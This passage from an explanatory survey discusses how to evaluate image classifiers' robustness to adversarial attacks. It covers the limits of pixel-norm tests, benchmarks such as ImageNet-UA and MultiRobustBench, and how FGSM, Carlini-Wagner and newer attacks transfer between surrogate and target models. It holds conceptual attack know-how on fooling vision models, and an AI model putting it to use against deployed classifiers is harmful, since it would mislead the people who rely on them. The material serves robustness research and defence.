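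The test also shows why a set of attacks should include different kinds. On one of the 13 defences, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. Tuning PGD's step size alone would have missed much of that defence's weakness.

A check that takes less computation is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the input, which should reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read ballots, found that one network still had 16% accuracy after an iterative attack with the maximum ℓ∞ budget. Every iterative attack had trouble on that type of network with the cross-entropy loss, so running several of them would not have helped.

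Some evaluators instead look at the path an attack takes, for instance by checking whether the loss has levelled off. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. One network was trained against attacks with ε = 0.1 and another against attacks with ε = 0.2. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

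| Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The loss rose and levelled off similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. But their accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by almost 60 points, and Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before their first error.

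The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have similar accuracy (73% and 75%) and similar curves are expected. The experiment also covers only one small architecture and one dataset. It does show that a smooth, settled loss curve at one budget does not rule out a collapse at twice that budget. Agreement between successive gradients was no better as a sign of strength. At the first step, the gradients agreed much more closely on the network trained at ε = 0.1 (average cosine 0.758, against 0.198 for the other network), yet this was the network that collapsed.

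### When a fixed set of attacks is adequate

To show that a model is fragile, almost any attack will do. The choice of attacks becomes important when the score is high.

Croce and colleagues accept a model on RobustBench only if it meets three conditions:

- its gradients are generally not zero, which excludes models that round their inputs;
- it always gives the same output for the same input;
- it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

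They know of no standard set of attacks that works reliably on models that don't meet these conditions, and a tester has to design one for each case. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks meet the conditions. The k-winners-take-all network seems to meet them too, even though its gradients are almost useless, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a sound result.

AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and the RobustBench leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy that any other attack has found. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, that figure was at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. Results from other attacks matter because researchers can end up designing defences around a fixed test. Talluri cites a later attack, designed for models in which one part of the loss dominates another, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

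FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are together much weaker than AutoAttack, since all three need gradients and usually only FGSM searches for ℓ∞ errors. On AttackBench's 2023 adversarially trained network, FGSM had an ℓ∞ optimality of 60.3%, compared with 99.8% for targeted APGD. On the same network, three libraries' versions of Carlini-Wagner reached an ℓ2 optimality of 94% to 96% even with fewer steps, compared with 98.4% for the best attack. On a conventional network, a well-implemented Carlini-Wagner attack can therefore give a fairly tight ℓ2 result alone, and adding DeepFool, which has an optimality of 50% or less, is unlikely to improve it much.

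## Does resistance to small pixel changes carry over to other kinds of change?

FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search only for changes that are small in a pixel norm, so even a perfect attack of this kind would miss other changes. An attacker might instead rotate a picture, bend it slightly, shift its colours or cover part of it with a patch. A photograph moved one pixel to the left looks almost the same to a person, but the pixel values along edges change, often by far more than 8/255. A model could therefore resist all three attacks and still misclassify the shifted photograph.

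### Why one norm is a poor guide to another

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, the changes that fit the ℓ∞ budget form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in the image, and those that fit the ℓ2 budget form a ball. FGSM moves every value by the full budget, which takes it to a corner of the cube. The ℓ2 length of that change is

8/255 × √3072 = 1.74

or about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. Even a random point in the cube has a typical ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √(3072/3) = 1.0, so nearly the whole cube lies outside the ball. The ball also extends far outside the cube, because it allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

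For example, two linear models might both give an image a score of 0.5. One uses a single value of the image, and the other adds up all 3,072 values with equal weights of 1/√3072. The table shows the smallest change that brings each score to zero in each norm, including ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes).

| The score depends on | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
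| All values equally | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

The two models would appear equally robust in ℓ2 under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. But FGSM with a budget of 8/255 fools only the second model, while an ℓ1 attack with a common budget of 12 fools only the first. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model can resist dense changes, spread over the whole image, and be much weaker against sparse ones, which the usual benchmarks leave out.

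*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, for a simple two-class problem, no model can resist both small ℓ∞ changes and small ℓ1 changes. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each of which leans towards the class by a tiny amount η and is otherwise noise. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands small ℓ∞ changes, but an ℓ1 attacker can reverse that feature by concentrating the whole change on it. Adding up the weak features instead protects against small ℓ1 changes, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, so that they all lean towards the wrong class. When ℓ∞ changes can be as large as 2η and ℓ1 changes as large as 2, every model has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer to every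 input.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between resisting ℓ∞ changes and resisting small rotations and shifts. An attacker who can move the image by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 places. A model that ignores all those places resists this attack, but it must then rely on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. They point out that their data are much simpler than real images, so the proofs don't show that real models must face the same conflict.

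### Thirty-two attacks on 100 classes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, looked for such conflicts in a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 100 classes of ImageNet at full resolution. They used five kinds of change:

- ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes to the pixels;
- JPEG changes, which alter the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store an image;
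- elastic deformation, which moves pixels short distances so that the picture bends smoothly.

Each kind of change came in six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks. The researchers trained networks against each kind at a range of sizes, then ran all 32 attacks on every network. The results form a grid with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack.

Much of the robustness carried over. Training against any of the other four kinds of change gave some protection against weak elastic deformation. Networks trained on ℓ2 changes were slightly less accurate than ℓ∞-trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks, but more accurate against everything else.

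Elastic deformation was the exception. Training on large elastic deformations generally made networks more accurate against them but less accurate against all four other kinds of change. Tests that used only elastic deformation would have missed this loss of accuracy.

A tester can easily exaggerate the lack of transfer by leaving out weak attacks. When Kang and colleagues deliberately left the smallest elastic deformations out of their grid, training against other changes seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. A fair comparison needs a range of sizes for each attack, from ones that have little effect to ones that defeat even a network trained against them.

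### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the same group turned this method into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA and added attacks that use simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped texture known as Gabor noise. Each attack adjusts details, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to mislead the model as much as possible.

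The benchmark adds up a network's accuracy at six sizes of an attack and divides the total by the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained specifically against that attack. The table gives scores for several networks on the 100-class dataset, with training budgets on the 255-point brightness scale. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks were trained against: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

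| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ℓ∞ | Score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the score on unseen attacks. But raising the training budget ε from 4 to 16 added 17 points to the ℓ∞ score and lowered the score on unseen attacks by almost 5. A developer who chose between these two networks by ℓ∞ score would pick the one that does worse on unseen attacks. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the decline, since the benchmark includes weak attacks. It can't explain all of it, because the ℓ2-trained network scores much higher on unseen attacks than the ℓ∞ network with ε = 16, despite similar clean accuracy.

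A revised version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023), has 19 attacks. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. The next table shows results on the full ImageNet, in per cent. The "Kaleidoscope" attack overlays coloured polygons on the picture.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Eight unseen attacks | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
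| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 |

ConvNeXt-V2-large got every image wrong under the ℓ∞ attack, yet it was nearly twice as accurate on the unseen attacks as the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, a large network that learned from a huge image collection without labels, had the best average of all without any adversarial training. A network with a higher ℓ∞ score can therefore be less accurate than another under other attacks. These networks also differ in training data, size and design, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of ℓ∞ training.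 On ResNet-50 alone, that training raised the average accuracy on unseen attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training because its average is higher, 13.9% against 10.0%. The JPEG attack accounts for that whole gap. Over the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 training and 10.4% for ℓ∞ training. The 2019 grid is better evidence for ℓ2 training because the advantage there extended to every kind of change except ℓ∞.

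Kaufmann and colleagues compared their results with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of accidental damage such as noise and blur. Networks that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well against random snow or pixelation. When an attack optimised the same effects, the results looked more like those for ℓp attacks. A classifier that copes with real snowfall may therefore still fail on snow effects that an attacker has optimised.

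Training on randomly altered pictures helps somewhat against deliberate attacks. In the 2019 version of the benchmark, one such method, AugMix, raised a ResNet-50's score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. In the later version, another such method, PixMix, gave 15.0% average accuracy against unseen attacks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 gave 37.3%, and combining the two gave 45.1%.

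### Training against several changes at once

If a network resists mainly the kinds of change it trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds. Tramèr and Boneh did this by altering each training image with every kind of change, then training the network either on all the altered versions or only on the most damaging one. Networks trained on the most damaging version usually made 5 to 10 percentage points more errors on a given attack than a network trained against that attack alone.

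An MNIST network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks appeared to resist all three, but kept only about 52% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients. It had learned to resist ℓ∞ changes and to mask its gradients against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks into one. At each step, the combined attack tries a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A CIFAR-10 network trained on this attack had 47.0% accuracy when an attacker could choose the worst of the three norms for each image, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. The budgets were 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. *S2O* (2026) reports a new best result on this kind of test at two sets of budgets.

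Training against several norms together helps much less with changes outside those norms. On the 100-class ImageNet benchmark, training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone and raised the best score against unseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training against both ℓ∞ and elastic deformation produced scores of at most 65 on elastic attacks, while training against elastic deformation alone reached 91.

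An attacker can also combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use part of one budget and part of another. Mixing ℓ1 with ℓ∞ changes helped the attacker little on CIFAR-10 networks, but mixing a small rotation with a small ℓ∞ change was more effective than using either alone. Testing a model against a list of separate attacks can therefore overstate its robustness, even when the worst case is reported.

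### How robust models fare on a wider set of attacks

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of change at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. They divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained against the same attack. A model trained on changes under three norms had the best average, 67.76 out of 100. A model trained on ℓ2 changes alone came second with 65.44. Both had extra training data.

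None of the 16 models scored above 3.30 on the attack it handled worst, and every model did worse than random guessing on at least one of the 180 attacks. Models struggled most with attacks that move pixels. On elastic deformation, no model scored above 38.48 even when averaged over the 20 strengths.

More recent results show the same pattern in plain accuracies. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks on one norm and tested them on 12 attacks. The table gives a selection of the accuracies in per cent.

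| Attack | Trained on ℓ2 (0.5) | Trained on ℓ∞ (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 85.5 |
| ℓ2 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| Elastic deformation | 45.1 | 51.0 |
| Colour shift | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 36.8 |
| Pixelation | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| Spatial warp (StAdv) | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 44.3 | 48.7 |
| Worst of the 12 for each image | 0.1 | 1.3 |

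Here ℓ∞ training has the better average, so the advantage ℓ2 training showed in 2019 doesn't hold for every dataset, budget and choice of attacks. The two warping attacks both move pixels around, but the ℓ2-trained network kept 45.1% accuracy under one and 0.8% under the other. One of them, the elastic attack, adapts StAdv so that neighbouring pixels move together. To judge a claim that a model resists "spatial changes", a reader needs to know the exact attack and its budget.

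The researchers improved these figures by penalising the network during training when a change to the image changed its logits. Adding the penalty to ℓ2 training raised accuracy from 33.7% to 51.0% under colour shifts and from 0.8% to 17.4% under StAdv, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The best variant they list, which combines ℓ∞ training with a penalty based on random noise, had 8.4% accuracy against the worst of the 12 attacks for each image, which is less than the 10% a program would get by giving every image the same label.

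Training a network on a new attack can undo its protection against earlier ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained an ℓ2-trained network further on StAdv alone. Its accuracy rose from 2.1% to 54.5% under StAdv, but fell from 69.7% to 45.5% under ℓ2 attacks and from 28.4% to 6.1% under ℓ∞ attacks. Further training on ℓ∞ attacks then cut its accuracy under StAdv to 11.2%. The logit penalty made these drops smaller. Training on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and colour attacks together from the start gave a worst-case accuracy of 37.4% across the four.

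*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks, including "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in some way other than by small pixel changes. It reports that training on ℓp changes improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to ℓp changes. This may be partly because the experiment started from a network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, so it had ℓp robustness to lose and less to gain.

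### The case for a narrow test

There is a reasonable argument for continuing to measure robustness in pixel norms, because models that gain it often gain some robustness to other kinds of change. Adversarial training on pixel changes improved results on unseen attacks in both versions of ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues, who argue for a broader test, describe robustness to ℓp attacks and to unforeseen attacks as "correlated, but distinct".

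A pixel norm also has an exact definition, so two research groups can test the same claim and get comparable answers. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around clearly defined threat models that match the ones used in training. Nobody can specify every change that preserves a picture's meaning, so a broader benchmark has to choose attacks and their sizes, and its results depend on that choice. For example, the JPEG attack alone affected the comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

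Broad tests also take much more computation. MultiRobustBench needed 2,880 evaluations for 16 models, and it covers only CIFAR-10 because running it on ImageNet would have taken too long. There is little theory to help testers choose a smaller set of attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, notes that when a defence resists one attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will resist.

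These are good reasons to use a narrow test to compare training methods, where a gain at a fixed budget is a clear result, but weaker reasons to rely on one when choosing a model for use. If an adversarially trained network scores high in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, it probably also resists many other changes better than the same network would without that training. But it could still fail almost completely under a particular attack such as StAdv, and no result from FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner would reveal that.

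## Do examples made with these attacks fool other models?

FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all need a model's gradients, which an outsider usually can't get. But an attacker can train or download another model for the same task, run the attack on that surrogate, and send the altered inputs to the real target. This transfer attack succeeds if the target also gets them wrong. The attacks that work best on the surrogate often don't transfer best.

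### Why adversarial examples transfer

Suppose that the attacker has the original two-pixel classifier, s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.2, and wants to fool a second one:

s₂(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1

Both classifiers give the input (0.6, 0.5) a score of 1 and put it in class A. The table shows the results of three changes computed on the first classifier alone.

| Attack on the first classifier | Change | ℓ2 length | First score | Second score |
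|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distortion | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.04 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | (−0.20, 0.20) | 0.283 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.5 | (−0.18, 0.24) | 0.300 | −0.50 | −0.44 |

The smallest change brings the first classifier exactly to its boundary but leaves the second just short of its boundary. DeepFool's final 2% push still leaves the second score at 0.02, so it doesn't fool the second classifier. FGSM and the high-confidence version of Carlini-Wagner go well past the first boundary, and both fool the second classifier.

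Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much damage a transferred change does. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, and the target is roughly linear over that distance, then

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

The same formula gives the fall in the two-pixel score. The second classifier's gradient has length 5, and its cosine with the first classifier's gradient is 0.96, so a step of 0.2 lowers its score by 0.2 × 5 × 0.96 = 0.96. A step of 0.208 would have fooled it. But if the second classifier's weights were (4, 3), its gradient would be at a right angle to the first one's, and no step along the first gradient, however large, would change its score.

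Two models trained on similar data for the same task are likely to be similar. In Tramèr and Boneh's simple problem, every model that relies on the many weak features is vulnerable to the same small changes. Real networks may also share such features. Some evidence comes from attacks that target features inside the surrogate instead of its final output. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and found that the most transferable attacks of this type tried to separate features that matter to many models from ones peculiar to the surrogate.

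Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks and found that adversarial examples transferred between them even though their gradients were almost at right angles to one another. For one image, they mapped each network's predictions over a plane containing the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and a random direction. The decision boundaries of all five networks nearly coincided, and all of them lay closer to the image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

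These findings conflict less than they seem to. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would be nearly 20 times what chance produces, even though it would look like zero in most tables. By the formula above, a large enough change can also make up for weak alignment, and Liu and colleagues used large changes.

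### Why the strongest white-box attack need not transfer best

The first reason, visible in the two-pixel table, is that DeepFool and the standard Carlini-Wagner attack search for the nearest error. They therefore stop at the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Liu and colleagues could fool each network with changes of less than 2 brightness levels out of 255 (measured as a root mean square, the typical change per value), but these examples transferred poorly. In their map, VGG-16's region of correct answers also had a small hole where only VGG-16 made a mistake. A minimum-distance attack is good at finding such holes, but examples from them don't fool other models.

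Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of distance past the boundary. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one with the confidence parameter κ set to values from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, the attack needed κ = 40 to reach 100%. This gave them a second way to break distillation, one that didn't use the distilled network's gradients. They recommended the test for any new defence, since attackers can easily bypass a defence that doesn't stop transferred examples.

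MNIST is an easy case. κ is also not comparable across networks, because one network's logits may be ten times as large as another's. Two studies that both report "κ = 40" may have used attacks of very different strength. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* that at κ = 40 the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network that was one of the most fragile they tested.

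The second reason is that an attack can fit the surrogate too closely. The curved two-pixel classifier from earlier shows how:

s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.2 + 20(x₁ − 0.6)²

Suppose the attacker uses it as the surrogate, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.23, and the target is again the second classifier, s₂. PGD with small steps lowers the first pixel by only 0.075, the best value for attacking the surrogate. Its full change, (−0.075, 0.23), fools the surrogate with a score of −0.03, but the target still classifies the example correctly with a score of 0.01. FGSM moves both pixels by the full 0.23, which fails on the surrogate with a score of 0.45 but fools the target with a score of −0.61.

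PGD's perturbations fooled the surrogate but not the target because they exploited peculiarities of the surrogate that the target didn't share. An attack that takes many small steps fits its perturbations to more of these peculiarities than an attack that takes one large step.

### What happened between ImageNet networks

Early work on transfer used small datasets such as MNIST. To find out whether transfer also happened between large networks, Liu and colleagues took VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths, and chose 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. They attacked each network and tested the adversarial images on the other four.

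Their main attack used numerical optimisation, as Carlini-Wagner does, but without any penalty on distance. They also tried a fast gradient attack, which takes one step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. For both, the typical change was about 23 brightness levels out of 255. The optimisation attack fooled its own network every time and another network 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The fast gradient attack failed on its own network for 1% to 5% of images but did slightly better on other networks, averaging 82% success against 80%. Random noise transferred far worse than either attack, so the networks weren't failing on just any damaged picture.

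Examples transferred far less often when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Those that produced the chosen class on one network produced it on another at most 4% of the time, and larger changes to the image did not help. Single-step attacks seldom produced the chosen class even on the network they were computed on. In the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible answers.

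They then made examples to fool four networks at once and tested them on the fifth. A change that works on four different networks can't depend much on the peculiarities of one. The table shows how often, in per cent, the fifth network gave the attacker's chosen answer and how often it gave any wrong answer.

| Network left out | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38 | 100 |
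| ResNet-101 | 43 | 99 |
| ResNet-50 | 46 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 24 | 94 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 95 |

The ResNets were easier targets partly because two close relatives were always among the four surrogates. Using several surrogates made untargeted attacks more reliable and also reduced the typical change from about 23 levels to 17. For targeted attacks, the typical change rose to about 30.

All of these changes are large by the standards of robustness benchmarks, where the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8 levels. The typical change was two to four times that. The study shows that networks share weaknesses, but not how often the very small changes that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are built to find would fool more than one network.

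### Which surrogates work

Demontis and colleagues tested how the attacker's choice of surrogate affects transfer. They trained six kinds of model to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind, which differed mainly in how strongly training discouraged the model from fitting the data too closely. The surrogate and the target never shared training images, and the attacker couldn't query the target.

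The simpler version was the better surrogate for all five kinds of model that can be attacked with gradients, and each difference was statistically significant. It remained better when the attacker had only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images. A complex model's loss surface has many bumps that depend on which images were in its training set, so an attack on it may climb a bump that the target's surface doesn't have. However, examples need larger changes to fool a simple surrogate.

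Complex targets were more vulnerable than simple targets of the same kind. They had longer gradients, and by the formula above a longer gradient means more damage from the same change. The researchers repeated the experiment on Android malware and found the same pattern, both for the models used to craft the examples and for the targets. But random forests, which were easy to fool with digits, were much harder to fool with malware. With digits, an ℓ2 attack alters nearly every pixel, and a tree may base its decision on whether one pixel is above 0.002. With malware, the attack could alter only a few features, which usually left most of the trees unaffected.

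These are small two-class models, and the researchers warn that complexity can be compared only within one learning algorithm. The result is not good evidence for using small networks to attack large ones. Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks in all 306 ordered pairs and found that the two VGG networks were by far the best surrogates. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, was one of the largest networks in the study. Su and colleagues suggest that the VGG networks work well as surrogates because later networks build on their plain design.

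They also found that transfer between two networks can work much better in one direction than the other. Examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did much worse on VGG. Within one family, such as the ResNets, examples made on a network of one depth often fooled networks of other depths nearly every time. Resizing an example to fit another network's input could weaken it considerably, so they cropped or padded the images instead.

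### Does the old ranking of attacks survive?

Su and colleagues also found that, among untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred at least as well as its iterative version (PGD without the random start), which transferred at least as well as Carlini-Wagner. Fewer steps gave better transfer. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one by white-box strength, and people often cite this kind of result to argue that FGSM matters more to an outside attacker than Carlini-Wagner does.

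But this ranking compares heavily altered images with barely altered ones, because the attacks weren't allowed changes of the same size. The iterative attack had budgets of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 77 brightness levels, and its transfer improved as the budget grew. Carlini-Wagner minimizes the change. Raising κ improved its transfer only slightly, but even then it wasn't allowed changes as large as those of the other two attacks.

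Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, removed this difference. They took 496 images that five ImageNet networks all classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. They let each attack run far past the boundary, with κ = 50 for Carlini-Wagner, then clipped every pixel value to within a fixed distance of the original and rounded it to a whole number. The table shows each attack's average success rate (%) over the five networks, using its best surrogate. The average includes networks used to make the examples, so the figures somewhat overstate transfer.

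| Largest change (out of 255) | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 | 63 | 70 | 62 |
| 30 | 71 | 81 | 71 |
| 50 | 83 | 88 | 81 |
| 70 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

When a tester sets Carlini-Wagner to produce confident errors and gives it the same perturbation budget as FGSM, the two transfer about equally well across the whole range, though the iterative attack does better in the middle. Most of Carlini-Wagner's reputation for poor transfer therefore seems to come from its usual goal of making tiny changes.

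In their benchmark, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that FGSM examples fooled other models more often than examples from the iterative attack did. They made all examples on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and tested them on seven other undefended networks and five defences. FGSM fooled these twelve models on an average of 28.7% of images, and the iterative attack on 21.7%. On the ResNet-50 itself, FGSM succeeded on only 49.2% of images, and the iterative attack on 99.6%.

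Wang and colleagues kept the iterative attack within the budget at every step, so it could adapt its changes to the surrogate under that limit, as PGD did on the curved two-pixel classifier. Petrov and Hospedales instead ran it for 100 steps without that limit and cut the result back to the budget afterwards. Their study also used older networks and, for each attack, the surrogate that worked best.

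Even at an equal ℓ∞ budget, FGSM's changes are usually longer in ℓ2 than an iterative attack's, because some of the iterative steps cancel out. When Liu and colleagues matched attacks by ℓ2 length, FGSM transferred worse than both the plain gradient step and the optimisation attack. Once the sizes match, the ranking of the three methods depends on the norm, the number of steps and the pair of models.

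### What transfers best now

None of the three attacks is a good choice today for fooling an unknown model. The table shows results, in per cent, from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The last column is the average over the twelve models other than the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
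| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
| DRA | 94.3 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 85.8 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 90.4 |

The better methods are all designed to keep the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. Momentum averages the current gradient with earlier ones, which smooths out changes of direction specific to the surrogate. MEF searches for a change that still works when the image shifts slightly, on the theory that a flat region of high loss on one model is more likely to have high loss on another. DRA doesn't change the attack but retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data. OPS computes gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

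The vision transformer, whose internal design is very different from the ResNet-50's, resisted both versions of FGSM about nine times out of ten. OPS fooled it on nine images out of ten with the same ℓ∞ budget. A developer who tested it only with transferred FGSM examples would have concluded that outsiders could rarely fool it.

Targeted attacks have also improved, though unevenly. The strongest in one group of the benchmark, L2T, learns which image transformations to apply at each step. It produced the attacker's chosen class on 42% to 94% of images for the seven other undefended networks. In 2016, Liu and colleagues had managed at most 4% from a single surrogate. Against four of the five defences, L2T succeeded less than 3% of the time. OPS did worse than L2T on the undefended networks but reached 45% on an adversarially trained network, so the failure of one transfer attack is weak evidence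 that another will fail.

### What a transfer rate leaves out

Most papers report the share of examples that fool the target model. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) objects to this practice because fooling a robust surrogate takes a large change to the input, and a large change will fool almost any weaker model. The success rate will therefore be high even if the surrogate gave a poor direction for the change.

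They instead take only the direction from the surrogate and measure the distance along it at which the target first makes a mistake. They compare this distance, D, with W and Q. W is the distance that white-box attacks need on the target itself, and Q is the distance that a query attack needs when it can use only the target's answers to at most 2,000 queries.

transfer score = (Q − D) / (Q − W)

A score of 1 means the transfer attack is as good as having the target's parameters, and 0 means it is no better than the query attack. For the second two-pixel classifier, D is 0.208 and W is 0.2. If a query attack needed 0.3, the score would be 0.92.

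Real networks did much worse. Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet models on 100 images. A randomly chosen surrogate of a different design scored below zero on average, and even the best single surrogate for each target scored less than 0.5. Attacks usually transferred better between similar designs, but not always, and for about 40% of images some other surrogate would have beaten the best overall one. The researchers conclude that transfer is a smaller threat than people often assume, unless the attacker can find out which surrogate to use, and they propose a way to do that with a few queries.

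The comparison measures distance but not the number of queries, so it suits a target that will answer thousands of them. An attacker who gets only one attempt cannot use the query attack, however small its changes are. The distance D is also a best case for transfer, because finding it takes a few queries to the target.

The study tests directly how well DeepFool transfers, which is rare. DI, an attack designed for transfer that randomly resizes and pads the image, had a best score of 0.52, while the best ordinary white-box attack had 0.27. But DeepFool's directions beat DI's on images where a small change was enough. An attacker can therefore use DeepFool to find the easiest transferable errors if they keep its direction and lengthen the step.

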